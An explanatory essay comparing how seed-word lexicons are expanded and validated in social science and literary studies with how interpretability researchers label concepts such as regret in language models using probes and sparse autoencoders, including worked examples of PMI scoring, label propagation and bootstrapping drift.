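# Validating automatically labeled concepts in interpretability: lessons from seed-word lexicons

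## Two ways to turn examples into a measured concept

Social scientists and humanities scholars have long used seed words to score texts for concepts that nobody can observe directly, such as incivility, trust or regret. They start with a few words that are clear instances of the concept, expand them into a longer list, and count how often the listed words occur in each document. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, now attach concepts to numbers inside language models. Some train a detector on example texts. Others use an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the numbers and have a second language model describe each pattern in a few words. Each of these procedures produces a named score, and validation means checking that the score measures the concept it is named after.

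### Regret, measured three ways

People can recognize regret fairly consistently. In *ReDDIT*, Balouchzahi, Butt and colleagues (2022) gave three annotators written definitions and had them sort 3,425 Reddit posts into regret over something the writer did (1,503 posts), regret over something the writer failed to do (352) and no regret (1,570). Agreement was 0.78 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one post that they coded as regret, a student admits to cheating in geometry, feels awful about it and never wants to cheat again, but doesn't use the word "regret" or "sorry".

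A lexicon is a list of words, sometimes weighted, whose presence in a text counts as evidence of a concept. Starting from the seed words "sorry" and "regret", an automatic expansion step might add "apologize", "remorse" and "mistake", because they are used in similar ways in a large body of text. Many expansion methods use embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that represent words or texts. Training places the vectors of items that people use in similar ways near each other, so "sorry" ends up close to "apologize". Scored with the finished list, the geometry post would get close to zero, while a shop sign reading "We regret any inconvenience" would get points.

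A probe is a simple classifier that learns to detect a concept, such as regret, from a language model's activations on whole texts. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token (a word or a piece of one). In LLaMA-2-7B, each layer computes 4,096 of them per token. The usual kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts "regret" when the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until regretful and neutral examples fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

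Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models*, built a probe to detect regret. They gave LLaMA-2 models false evidence on a factual question to draw out a wrong answer, then a hint that cast doubt on the evidence, and finally the true evidence. The first answers served as examples without regret, while the final answers and some of the middle ones, which acknowledged the mistake, served as examples with regret. At the last layer, the probe classified between 97.3% and 99.7% of answers correctly, depending on model size, even with randomly chosen units disabled. But the final answers also came later in the exchange and followed a correction, so a probe could reach high accuracy by detecting either difference.

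In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) instead had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their examples. For each of 171 emotion words, including "regretful", "remorseful" and "sorry", they had it write 1,200 short stories about a character with that feeling and told it never to use the word or a direct synonym. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across emotions. The direction for "regretful" therefore comes from the kind of text that a seed-word lexicon misses.

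A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no examples of regret at all. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many features, few of which are active at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the general form. An encoder turns the activations h into feature strengths z, and a decoder rebuilds them as ĥ = b + Dz, where each column of D is the direction belonging to one feature. In a common version, training minimizes

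‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of z to zero. For the sentence "I regret selling the house", the few active features might include ones for regret, property and the first person. No one specifies these concepts in advance. Each feature label, a short description of what makes the feature active, is written afterwards. Usually a language model writes it by reading passages on which the feature is strongly active and naming what they have in common.

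One of the 16,384 features in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B is active on 0.216% of tokens, or about one in 460, according to Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features. In the model's output, the feature most strongly promotes forms of "regret", along with the Japanese and Chinese words for it. Three language models have labeled the feature, as "expressions of regret or remorse", "Variations of 'regret'" and "expressing regret about past actions". The first label describes an emotion, while the second describes a word. Read literally, the third leaves out regret over inaction, which Balouchzahi and colleagues put in a separate category.

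### Construct, reliability and validity

The concept a researcher wants to measure is called the construct, as distinct from the score that represents it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use socioeconomic status as an example. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it from income, education or occupation, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Income is a common proxy, but it can also be mismeasured. The British benefits system counted a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period, so it could treat two monthly paychecks of £1,000, received on March 30 and April 29, as a monthly wage of £2,000.

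Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when arbitrary choices in the procedure change. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the intended construct. Jacobs and Wallach use height to show that a measurement can be reliable without being valid. Each ruler reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more, so averaging more of these reports gives a more stable number that is still too high.

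Measuring a concept in text involves many more arbitrary choices than measuring length with a ruler, including the choice of seeds, corpus, model layer and prompt wording. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) wrapped each sentence in a fixed instruction before reading a model's activations. Across the seven wordings they tried, accuracy varied by 3 to 5 percentage points for one type of probe and by 7 to 9 for a rival method.

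*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), following Jacobs and Wallach, lists several kinds of evidence for validity. For a regret score, face validity means that the top-scoring posts look regretful to a reader. Content validity means that the score covers every relevant part of the construct, including regret over both inaction and action. Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures, such as human coding. Predictive validity means that it is linked to something observable outside the text. For example, people who regret a purchase should return it more often. Discriminant evidence shows that the score does not respond to a nuisance when regret stays fixed. A nuisance is an attribute that is distinct from regret but tends to accompany it, such as sadness or polite apology.

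### Where the procedures correspond

| Step | Seed-word lexicon | Probe | Labeled SAE feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples | A few words chosen by hand | Texts with and without the concept | General text, with no examples of the concept |
| Generalization | Expansion adds words that behave like the seeds | Training finds weights that separate the two sets | Training finds directions that rebuild activations from few features |
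| Naming | Before the list exists | Before the probe exists | After the feature exists |
| Testing | Compare scores with human coding | Compare predictions with labels on unseen texts | Check whether the label predicts activity on unseen texts |
| Use | Measure the concept in documents | Measure documents or monitor a model | Find concepts in a model, explain or change its output |

In all three procedures, software extends the starting material to cases that nobody has checked, and it can make mistakes there. Hazenoot and colleagues point out that a keyword list for environmental topics will pick up "green" in a sentence about a traffic light. They also measured how much the choice of procedure matters for a single construct, using 2,000 sentences, mostly from company reports and news, that expert annotators had marked as being about corporate governance or not. A classifier that used only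 the share of a sentence's words on a 16-term list reached an F1 score of 0.128. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1.) A model with 25 topics reached 0.373, and the best probe 0.733. Yet a classifier that learned a separate weight for each word and word pair classified 85.6% of the sentences correctly, against 86.4% for the best probe. The first measure therefore seems to do poorly more because its list is short and hand-made than because it relies on words.

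### Concept first or measure first

The naming row shows the main limit of the comparison. With lexicons and probes, researchers start from a concept and look for a way to measure it. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) is an example from social science. It picks anchor words for a psychological construct, draws an axis through their embeddings and scores posts from Keep, a Chinese fitness app, along that axis. It then compares the scores with human annotations and with records of how long users exercised. If the scores match these poorly, the researcher changes the anchors but not the construct.

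A feature label starts from a measure and looks for a concept. Humanities scholars know this order from topic models, which represent each document as a mixture of themes and each theme as a set of words with probabilities. The software might return a topic whose likeliest words are "wish", "mistake" and "back", and a scholar who reads the list then decides to call it regret. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, show that the resemblance is mathematical. They suppose that an embedding arises as D = Wa + noise, where the columns of W are topic directions and the entries of a, none of them negative, are the strengths of the topics. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the total strength follows an exponential distribution with rate β, and every mixture of topics is equally likely beforehand, then the most probable a is the one that minimizes

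‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β‖a‖₁

which is the SAE objective again. The result depends on some idealizations, among them that each document combines a great many small contributions and that the strengths of different topics are independent. Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are better understood as themes than as single-meaning controls on a model's behavior.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same contrast in terms of inputs and outputs. The concept is an input when a researcher wants to know whether a text mentions dogs, and an output when a researcher asks which concepts predict clicks on a headline. SAEs have done poorly on tasks where the concept is an input. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the activations.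 A researcher who already has examples labeled for regret has little reason to look for a regret feature.

Many people will search a catalog of labels anyway, because it is quick. Neuronpedia labels one GPT-2 Small feature "apologies and expressions of regret", and the tokens it promotes include "inconvenience", "interruption" and "sorry", the vocabulary of customer service. It labels a Gemma 2 2B feature "instances of regret and expressions of remorse", and lists "voluntarily", "remorse" and "penance" as its top tokens. The features differ even though their labels are nearly interchangeable. Someone who uses either one as a regret detector is treating a rough description of what the feature does as a definition of what it measures. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar habit in social science, "measurement by renaming", in which researchers take a convenient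 geometric quantity, usually the similarity of two embeddings, and give it the name of a construct without testing whether the two match.

### Tracking a concept and using it

"This feature represents regret" can mean that the feature's score tracks the concept, so that it is high for texts that express regret and low for others. It can also mean that the model uses the concept, so that changing the feature changes the model's output in a predictable way. Lexicon builders have needed only the first claim, since a word list plays no part in how an author writes a text. Some work with activations also needs only the first. *LLM-Measure* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) scores documents for social scientists by projecting a model's activations onto a direction for the concept. The model serves only as a measuring instrument, so it does not matter whether it uses that direction when writing.

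Evidence that a model's activations track a concept is easy to mistake for evidence that the model uses those activations. Cui and colleagues overwrote groups of activations, measured a probe's accuracy, and concluded that certain units have a causal role in expressions of regret. In the largest model, overwriting 7,889 of the 8,192 activations in the last layer lowered the probe's accuracy from 99.7% to 49.3%, whereas overwriting a random set of the same size did not lower it. With the chosen activations overwritten, the probe classed every answer as free of regret. This shows that the probe depends on those activations, but not whether the model would have written less regretful answers.

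Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction to the activations for an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is evidence that the model uses these directions, at least for those emotions and that task. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that even a successful edit can mislead, because it may change the answer through a mechanism that the model does not use without the edit.

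## How a list of seed words is grown into a lexicon

Researchers let software extend their word lists partly because people are bad at writing full lists from memory. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts asked 43 people, mostly undergraduates in political science, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare from 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare". The median list had eight words. Together the participants listed 149 different words, 66% of which only one person thought of. In a second task, about the Boston Marathon bombings, that share was 59%. Yet nearly all the words are easy to recognize as relevant once written down. King and colleagues relate this difficulty with recall to a known effect in memory research, in which seeing one item from a set helps people recall others, but seeing more than a few makes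 the rest harder to recall.

The researchers retrieved tweets with each of the 43 Boston lists and scored the tweets' sentiment with a fixed dictionary. Public reaction looked very negative with some lists, slightly negative with others, and positive with a few, because those few mostly retrieved expressions of community spirit.

People supply only the few seed words that come to mind easily, and an expansion method adds others. Methods differ in how they determine whether another word belongs with the seeds, and in when, if ever, a person checks the result.

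### Counting how often words occur together

An early method scores each candidate word by how often it occurs near the seeds. Turney and Littman, in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w₁, w₂) = log₂ [ p(w₁ and w₂) / (p(w₁) · p(w₂)) ]

One method starts with seven positive seeds, such as "good" and "excellent", and seven negative ones, such as "bad" and "poor". A word's score is the sum of its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the positive seeds minus the sum with the negative seeds.

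Suppose a researcher wants a scale that runs from pride to regret, with "proud" and "regret" as the only seeds. In an invented corpus of one million posts, "regret" occurs in 2,000, "proud" in 4,000 and the candidate "mistake" in 5,000. If the words were unrelated, "mistake" would share 10 posts with "regret" (2,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000) and 20 with "proud". It actually shares 80 with "regret" and 5 with "proud". The PMI with "regret" is log₂(80/10) = 3, the PMI with "proud" is log₂(5/20) = −2, and the score is the difference, 3 − (−2) = 5. "Mistake" would join the regret list, even though it names something people regret rather than the feeling itself.

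Turney and Littman took their counts from AltaVista, a search engine that could report how many pages contained two words within ten words of each other. Its index held about 350 million English pages, or roughly 100 billion words. They tested the method on 3,596 words from the General Inquirer, a hand-made lexicon begun in the 1960s, excluding words it tags as both positive and negative. The scores had the right sign for 82.8% of the words, and for 95.5% of the half with the strongest scores. With a corpus of only 10 million words, accuracy fell to 61.3% overall and to 47.3% for the half with the strongest scores, so a strong score no longer indicated that a word had been classified correctly.

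The only human step is choosing the seeds. Turney and Littman picked words that are positive or negative in almost any context, and they argued that such words define the concept rather than train the algorithm. They then replaced each seed with a word that had the same General Inquirer tag and nearly the same frequency, so that "excellent" became "commission" and "wrong" became "capital". The new seeds performed much worse. When 25 people rated all 28 words from 1 (negative in almost all contexts) to 5 (positive in almost all contexts), the original positive seeds averaged 4.5 and their replacements 3.9, while the original negative seeds averaged 1.4 and their replacements 2.4. A word can therefore have the correct tag in an established lexicon like the General Inquirer and still be a bad seed.

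### Finding the neighbors of the seeds

PMI favors words that occur beside the seeds. But two words with nearly the same meaning, such as "regret" and "remorse", may seldom occur in the same sentence, because a writer usually needs only one of them. Embeddings get around this by comparing the company that each word keeps. The simplest method averages the vectors of the seeds and returns the words whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way:

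cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Fast, Chen and Bernstein (2016) built *Empath*, a tool of this kind, on embeddings trained on 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction. They chose amateur fiction because it is full of explicit emotion and description. The tool adds the vectors of the seeds and the category's name. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the sum ranks words in the same order as the average would. From "clothing", "shirt" and "hat", the tool produces a list that includes "blazer", "vest" and "sweater", but also "plaid" and "wearing".

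Fast and colleagues compared the tool's word counts with those of LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a widely used hand-made dictionary. Across 12 categories that both cover, the average correlation was 0.90, about as high as for two other established lexicons. However, they had chosen the seeds and the cosine cut-off to match LIWC, using a separate set of documents. The result shows that a few seeds can reproduce a good list when that list is available for tuning, but a researcher who needs a new lexicon usually has no such list.

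In the same experiment, the category for death had the seeds "bury", "coffin", "kill" and "corpse". Without "kill", it lost words such as "war", "execute" and "murder", and its correlation with LIWC fell from 0.86 to 0.82. Dropping any of the other three had much less effect, as did replacing a seed with a synonym in most cases. A second seed for the same part of a concept therefore adds little. For regret, "apologize" would add little to "sorry", but a seed about missed chances could bring in regret over inaction.

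After expansion, Empath has three crowd workers rate how strongly each word relates to the category, on a four-point scale from "not related" to "strongly related", and keeps the word if at least two of them consider it at least weakly related. Filtering a category of 200 words cost $4.20. The workers accepted 96% of the words, and the filter raised the average correlation with LIWC only from 0.900 to 0.906, which was not statistically significant. Agreement fell in four of the 12 categories. In the work category, for example, the crowd removed "semester", which LIWC includes. Fast and colleagues still recommend the filter because it removes words that plainly don't belong, such as "yoga" under fashion. But raters can only remove words, so they can't restore part of a concept that the seeds missed.

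### Passing scores through a network of words

The neighbor method uses only a word's closeness to the seeds. Label propagation also reaches words close to the seeds' neighbors, or to the neighbors of those. *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora* (Hamilton, Clark and colleagues, 2016) uses label propagation in SentProp, a method for building sentiment lexicons from fairly small collections of text.

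SentProp takes in a corpus and two sets of ten seeds, one positive and one negative. It first computes the PMI of every pair of words, sets negative values to zero and compresses the resulting table into an embedding of 300 numbers per word. It then links each word to its nearest neighbors, with heavier links between more similar words. Finally, it spreads a score outward from one set of seeds by repeating this update until the scores stop changing:

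p⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = βTp⁽ᵗ⁾ + (1 − β)s

Here p holds one score per word, and s holds 1 divided by the number of seeds for each seed word and 0 for every other word. T holds the link weights, each divided by the square root of the product of the two words' total link weights, so that words with many links don't dominate. The first term passes part of each word's score to its neighbors, and the second adds score to the seeds at every step. A lower β gives the seeds more influence.

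Suppose "regret" is the only seed and is linked only to "remorse", which is also linked to "penance". With equal link weights and β = 0.5, the scores settle at about 0.58 for "regret", 0.24 for "remorse" and 0.08 for "penance". "Penance" gets a score even though it has no direct link to the seed.

SentProp runs the procedure once from the positive seeds and once from the negative ones. A word's final score is its positive score divided by the sum of its positive and negative scores, rescaled so that the scores of all words average zero.

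Hamilton and colleagues tested the method by trying to recreate hand-made lexicons. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a random positive word scores higher than a random negative one, so random scores would give 50. Densifier is a rival method that transforms the embeddings instead of passing scores along links.

| Lexicon to recreate | Words in the corpus | SentProp | Densifier | PMI with seeds |
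|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 20 million | 91.6 | 80.2 | 86.1 |
| Standard English | 20 million | 83.8 | 77.4 | 70.6 |
| Standard English | 100 billion | 90.6 | 93.3 | not tested |
| Twitter | 1 billion | 86.0 | 90.1 | not tested |

SentProp did best with the small corpora, which are what historians and people who study a single community usually have. But these figures leave out neutral words. When the methods also had to separate positive and negative words from neutral ones, SentProp's F1 scores were only 53 to 63 out of 100, even though the researchers supplied the correct proportion of neutral words. This task is harder and more relevant to a lexicon, since most words in a corpus have nothing to do with the concept. SentProp's performance also depended heavily on the embeddings. In preliminary tests on the historical corpus, switching to word2vec, another common type, with its default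 settings lowered performance by more than 40%.

People choose the seeds, but SentProp has no step in which anyone reviews the output. Instead, it checks reliability by repeating the procedure 50 times with a random seven of the ten seeds on each side and reporting how much each word's score varies. A score that changes a lot from run to run depends on a few particular seeds, but a stable score may still be wrong, because the same quirk of the corpus can affect every run.

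A word's sentiment can depend on the corpus, which makes it worth building a separate lexicon for each one. On Reddit, "soft" was positive in a forum for women's perspectives and negative in one about sports. Over 150 years of American English, more than 5% of positive and negative words switched to the opposite sentiment. "Sorry" went from a serious negative word, as in "a sorry state", to a neutral marker, as in "sorry about that". A regret lexicon grown from "sorry" would therefore pick up different things in old and new texts. For the historical lexicons, Hamilton and colleagues used the *Oxford English Dictionary* to confirm that their seeds had kept a stable sentiment.

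### Letting a person choose the words

King and colleagues designed their method around the finding that people recognize good keywords much better than they recall them. The user supplies a reference set of documents that are certainly about the concept, and a search set that mixes relevant and irrelevant documents. Classifiers are trained to tell the two sets apart. If at least one classifier misclassifies a search set document as a reference document, the software moves it to a target set, because it probably resembles the reference set. The software then sorts the words in the search set into two lists. A word goes on the target list if it occurs in a larger share of the target documents than of the others, for example in 5 of 10 target documents (50%) and 15 of the 50 others (30%). Each list starts with the words that best separate the target documents from the others.

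Next, the user checks both lists before any word enters the final list, picking words to search for or exclude, and can then run the whole procedure again. King and colleagues used the method to find posts that evaded Chinese censorship of the scandal around the politician Bo Xilai. One word it found was "hwd", which someone who knew the case could recognize as Neil Heywood, the British businessman whose murder was at the center of the scandal.

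They evaluated the algorithm on tweets about Boston from just before and just after the bombings, after removing the search terms that defined the sets. A single run put "fbi", "arrest" and "prayforboston" on the target list, but put "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, on the other list. The algorithm's top 145 words retrieved about as many relevant tweets as the 145 words that the 43 participants thought of, with far fewer irrelevant ones. No user took part in this test, so it shows that the ranking works but not how much a person's choices add.

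King and colleagues consider it a strength that users can refine or even replace their concept as they read the suggestions. This helps when exploring an unfamiliar topic, but it is risky for measurement, because a researcher who adjusts the concept to fit the list will always find that the two agree.

A written record of the choices would help readers judge whether this has happened. In *Embedding Concepts and Documents in One Space*, Chen (2020) says that researchers at political science conferences usually answer questions about validity with "Trust me. I've checked. See these examples." Chen argues that researchers reach their final scores through rounds of adjustment they rarely document, and that even a careful test of those scores does not reveal the adjustments. Chen proposes splitting the procedure into small steps, each with output that a person can read and correct before the next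 step begins.

### Words that rise and fall together

Literary scholars have instead judged whether words belong together by whether their use followed the same trend over time. In *A Quantitative Literary History of 2,958 Nineteenth-Century British Novels*, Heuser and Le-Khac (2012) wanted to trace changes in ideas through groups of related words. One of their first lists, for rural life, included "country", "land", "sheep" and "soil". "Country" followed a different trend from all the others, apparently because novelists more often used it to mean the nation. It was also by far the most common word, so the total for the list mostly reflected a word that didn't belong.

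The semantic cohort method begins with a few seeds, such as "integrity", "modesty", "sensibility" and "reason". A program then correlates each seed's frequency per decade with that of every other word that appears in all ten decades of the century. Words whose frequencies rise and fall with a seed's become candidates. For "tree", the program returned "elm", "beech" and "branch", but also "let's" and "muzzle". With only ten data points per word and thousands of words to compare, some close matches will be coincidences.

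Heuser and Le-Khac checked the meanings of the candidate words between two steps based on word frequencies. They first tried to pick out the related words themselves but found this too subjective, so they turned to the historical thesaurus of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which arranges word senses by meaning and took 44 years to compile. They used its categories to divide the candidates into narrower groups and add words to each one. Finally, they returned to the frequencies and removed rare words and any word whose trend ran against its group's.

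The largest group, words for social restraint such as "gentle", "reserve" and "mild", shrank from 155 words to 136 in this last step. Its share of all words in the novels fell from about 1 in 325 at the start of the century to 1 in 700 at the end. Since the last step removed so few words, the decline probably holds for most of this vocabulary. The sentiment group shrank from 116 words to 52, so its trend describes the words whose frequencies rose and fell together and is much weaker evidence about the language of feeling as a whole. Heuser and Le-Khac accept this limit and define a semantic cohort as a set of words that share both a meaning and a history.

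### Expanding with ready-made embeddings

Embeddings trained on general text let researchers expand a list without a large corpus of their own. *Generic Embedding-Based Lexicons for Transparent and Reproducible Text Scoring* (Moez, 2024) uses public GloVe embeddings, trained on Wikipedia and news reports, and public FastText embeddings, trained on a large crawl of the web. The user supplies seeds for two opposite poles. Each candidate word's score is the sum of its cosine similarities to one set of seeds minus the sum for the other. This is Turney and Littman's formula with cosine similarity in place of PMI.

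Moez prefers general embeddings because a word can pick up associations from one corpus that it lacks in ordinary English, whereas Hamilton and colleagues built their own embeddings to capture such associations. In parliamentary debates, for example, "war" and "health" are often just names of policy areas. Researchers can also reuse a general lexicon across studies, but it will miss cases like "soft" on Reddit, where a community uses a word in its own way.

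The researcher checks the ranked list at the end, reading down it and cutting it off where the words start to look much less relevant. Moez calls the final size arbitrary and suggests weighting words by their scores, so that doubtful words near the end count for less.

In one of the tests, the lexicons and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 400 reviews of conference papers, and Moez measured how well each set of scores predicted the reviewers' own ratings. The FastText lexicon explained 4.0% of the variation, GPT-4o 4.2%, and Lexicoder, a sentiment dictionary merged from older lists and tested by human coders, 8.5%. When the scores were used to predict how positive the text seemed to the researchers who had compiled the reviews, FastText explained 10.9%, Lexicoder 10.8%, and GPT-4o 8.5%. All of these figures are low, and the comparison is a poor guide to what language models can do because, according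 to its own output, GPT-4o used a simple sentiment library to produce its scores.

Software can also keep expanding a list almost indefinitely by using the words it has just added to find more. *OpenGloss* (2025), a general dictionary, grew this way from a set of seed concepts to related terms, synonyms and broader categories, and gained 76,901 entries missing from a standard American word list. A general dictionary can include them all, but in a lexicon for a single concept, every round can add words further from the seeds' meaning.

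## How repeated expansion drifts away from the concept

Repeated expansion can turn a lexicon into a list for a different concept, a problem researchers call semantic drift. Each added word becomes a new seed, so one doubtful addition can lead to many more. In a method that runs once, such as Empath, a bad word doesn't bring in others.

### From words to contexts and back

The standard form of repeated expansion is bootstrapping, which Riloff and Jones proposed in 1999 to build lexicons from raw text. The software collects the contexts in which the seeds occur, keeps the most typical ones and looks for other words that occur in those contexts. The best-scoring words join the list, and the next round starts from the longer list.

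Software that expands a lexicon from the seeds "regret" and "remorse" might pick up the context "expressed deep ___ over", which also fits "concern". Once "concern" is on the list, the software might pick up "growing ___ about", which fits "speculation" and "interest". Each step looks reasonable, but the last two words have nothing to do with regret.

Drift can start even with a correct word. *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (McIntosh and Curran, 2009) gives the example of a list of women's first names. "Iris" and "Rose" belong on the list, but they also occur in contexts about flowers, which bring in the names of other flowers. Drift can also start with a context that fits almost anything. *Graph-based Analysis of Semantic Drift in Espresso-like Bootstrapping Algorithms* (Komachi, Kudo and colleagues, 2008) describes a search for tourist sites that starts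 from "Geneva" and "Bali". The search picks up the contexts "pictures" and "photos", and through them "Britney Spears".

### Why the seeds lose their influence

Komachi and colleagues explained drift by reducing a bootstrapping algorithm called Espresso to a few lines of algebra. Let M be a table with a row for each context and a column for each word, whose entries record how strongly the two go together. Let i hold one score per word, starting at 1 for the seeds and 0 for all other words. Each round first scores the contexts, p = Mi, and then uses them to score the words again, i = Mᵀp. A full round therefore multiplies the word scores by A = MᵀM, and after n rounds they are

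iₙ = Aⁿi₀

apart from a constant that rescales all scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

Suppose a corpus contains only two words of interest. "Regret" occurs in three contexts and "concern" in five, and they share one of these contexts. If M simply records whether a word occurs in a context, A counts the contexts that each pair of words shares:

| | regret | concern |
|---|---|---|
| **regret** | 3 | 1 |
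| **concern** | 1 | 5 |

With "regret" as the only seed, the scores for "regret" and "concern" develop as follows:

(1, 0) → (3, 1) → (10, 8) → (38, 50)

In the third round, "regret" gets 3 × 10 + 1 × 8 = 38 and "concern" gets 1 × 10 + 5 × 8 = 50, so "concern" overtakes the seed. It grows faster because it occurs in more contexts, which has nothing to do with its meaning. If "concern" is the seed instead, the scores for "regret" and "concern" are (0, 1), (1, 5), (8, 26) and (50, 138). From either seed, the ratio of "regret" to "concern" approaches 1 to 2.41.

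These proportions form the leading eigenvector of A. An eigenvector is a set of scores that multiplication by A enlarges without changing their proportions, and the leading one grows fastest. Here the leading eigenvector grows by a factor of 5.41 per round and the other by 2.59. Any starting scores are a mixture of the two, and the seed determines only how much of each the mixture contains. The second part roughly halves relative to the first each round, so the seed's influence fades. The same happens with any number of words, as long as shared contexts link them all, directly or through other words. Komachi and colleagues point out that HITS, an algorithm that ranks web pages by their links, has the same mathematics and the same problem, because pages on the dominant topic rise to the top whatever the user searched for.

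Espresso itself keeps only the best-scoring items in each round, which might prevent drift. To test this, Komachi and colleagues used 394 passages containing the word "bank", which has ten senses in the data. They took each test passage as the only seed, ran the algorithm, and let the highest-scoring training passages vote on the sense. If the seed loses influence, more and more passages end up with the most common sense, the bank of a river. The table shows the percentage of passages that each method classified correctly.

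| Method | Most common sense | Other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Espresso without filtering | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Espresso with filtering, run until scores settle | 100.0 | 30.2 |
| Espresso with filtering, stopped after the best round | 94.4 | 67.4 |
| Regularized Laplacian | 92.1 | 62.8 |

Without filtering, the algorithm assigned every passage to the river sense from the ninth round on. Filtering only slowed the drift. Stopping after the seventh round worked well, but the best round to stop at varies by task, and finding it requires passages with known answers.

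The regularized Laplacian avoids the problem by changing the formula. It replaces A with L = D − A, where D is a diagonal table that holds the sum of each row of A, and computes the scores in one step:

i = (I + βL)⁻¹i₀

Here, I is the identity matrix, and β controls how far scores spread from the seeds. In the example, the row sums are 4 and 6, so the rows of L are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With β = 1, "regret" scores 2/3 and "concern" 1/3. As β grows, both scores approach 1/2, but "concern" never scores higher than the seed. The subtraction cancels the entries 3 and 5, so being common no longer raises a word's score. It also reduces the weight of words that share very general contexts with many others.

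Komachi and colleagues used a normalized version of L in their experiments. The formula then gives the same result as SentProp's update, except that the two methods build the links between words and define β differently. SentProp's seeds therefore also keep their influence.

Across all the nouns in the dataset, the regularized Laplacian classified 67.1% of passages correctly, and its accuracy barely depended on β. Filtered Espresso reached 66.5% when stopped after the best round but only 46.9% when run until the scores settled, which is worse than the 54.5% achieved by always guessing the most common sense.

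### How precision falls along the list

McIntosh and Curran measured drift in actual lexicons by having experts check the words in the order the software had added them. They used about 16 million biomedical abstracts from the MEDLINE database to grow lists for ten categories: antibodies, cells, cell lines, diseases, drugs, molecular functions, mutations, proteins and genes, symptoms, and tumors. Each list started from five seeds, such as "asthma", "hepatitis", "tuberculosis", "HIV" and "malaria" for diseases. The software used the two words on either side of a term as its context. It added five words to every list in each of 200 rounds. Two experts judged whether words belonged, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.86 and 0.99 before they discussed their disagreements.

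The table gives precision, the percentage of added words that belong, averaged over the ten categories. WMEB and BASILISK are two bootstrapping algorithms.

| Method | Words 1–200 | Words 401–600 | Words 801–1,000 | First 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMEB | 90.3 | 82.3 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| WMEB, bagging with checked words | 95.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| WMEB, bagging with its own output | 92.9 | 80.7 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
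| WMEB, drift filter | 90.5 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 82.8 |
| BASILISK | 76.3 | 67.8 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

A researcher who checked only the first 200 words from WMEB would estimate precision at 90.3% and miss the fall to 62.0% at the end. These figures are averages, and precision differed widely between categories. Among words 801 to 1,000, only 41.5% of the supposed antibodies and 33.0% of the supposed mutations were correct.

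The results also depended on the seeds. McIntosh and Curran drew ten random sets of seeds from words the experts had already accepted. For the first 100 words, precision ranged from 79.3% to 93.5% with WMEB and from 58.3% to 78.8% with BASILISK. How well a set of seeds worked with one algorithm barely predicted how well it worked with the other. On average, two BASILISK lists for the same category shared only 18% of their first 100 words.

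The lists drifted from their categories even though every random seed was a correct member of its category. For words 401 to 600, WMEB's precision was between 61.4% and 74.5% with random seeds, compared with 82.3% with seeds the researchers had hand-picked to be as unambiguous as possible. Choosing seeds carefully therefore seems to matter more as the list grows.

Bagging uses this variation to improve the list. McIntosh and Curran ran each algorithm 50 times with different random seeds and ranked words by how many of the 50 lists they appeared on. Drawing the seeds from checked words helped most near the top of the list, but it required about 2,100 such words, enough to make bootstrapping largely unnecessary. They therefore also drew seeds from the first 500 words of an earlier, unchecked run, favoring words near the top. For words 801 to 1,000, this raised WMEB's precision from 62.0% to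 72.1% but lowered BASILISK's from 58.3% to 49.6%, probably because BASILISK's first run contained more errors.

The drift filter checks each candidate t before it joins the list:

drift(t) = (average similarity of t to the first n words) / (average similarity of t to the last m words)

Similarity here means that two words occur in similar contexts. The filter rejects candidates with a ratio below 0.2, which fit the newest words much better than the early ones. The best setting used the first 100 words as the early ones and the last five as the newest. It raised precision among words 801 to 1,000 to 87.5% for antibodies and 92.0% for mutations. Applying the filter only after the list was finished brought no improvement, because the bad words had already brought in others.

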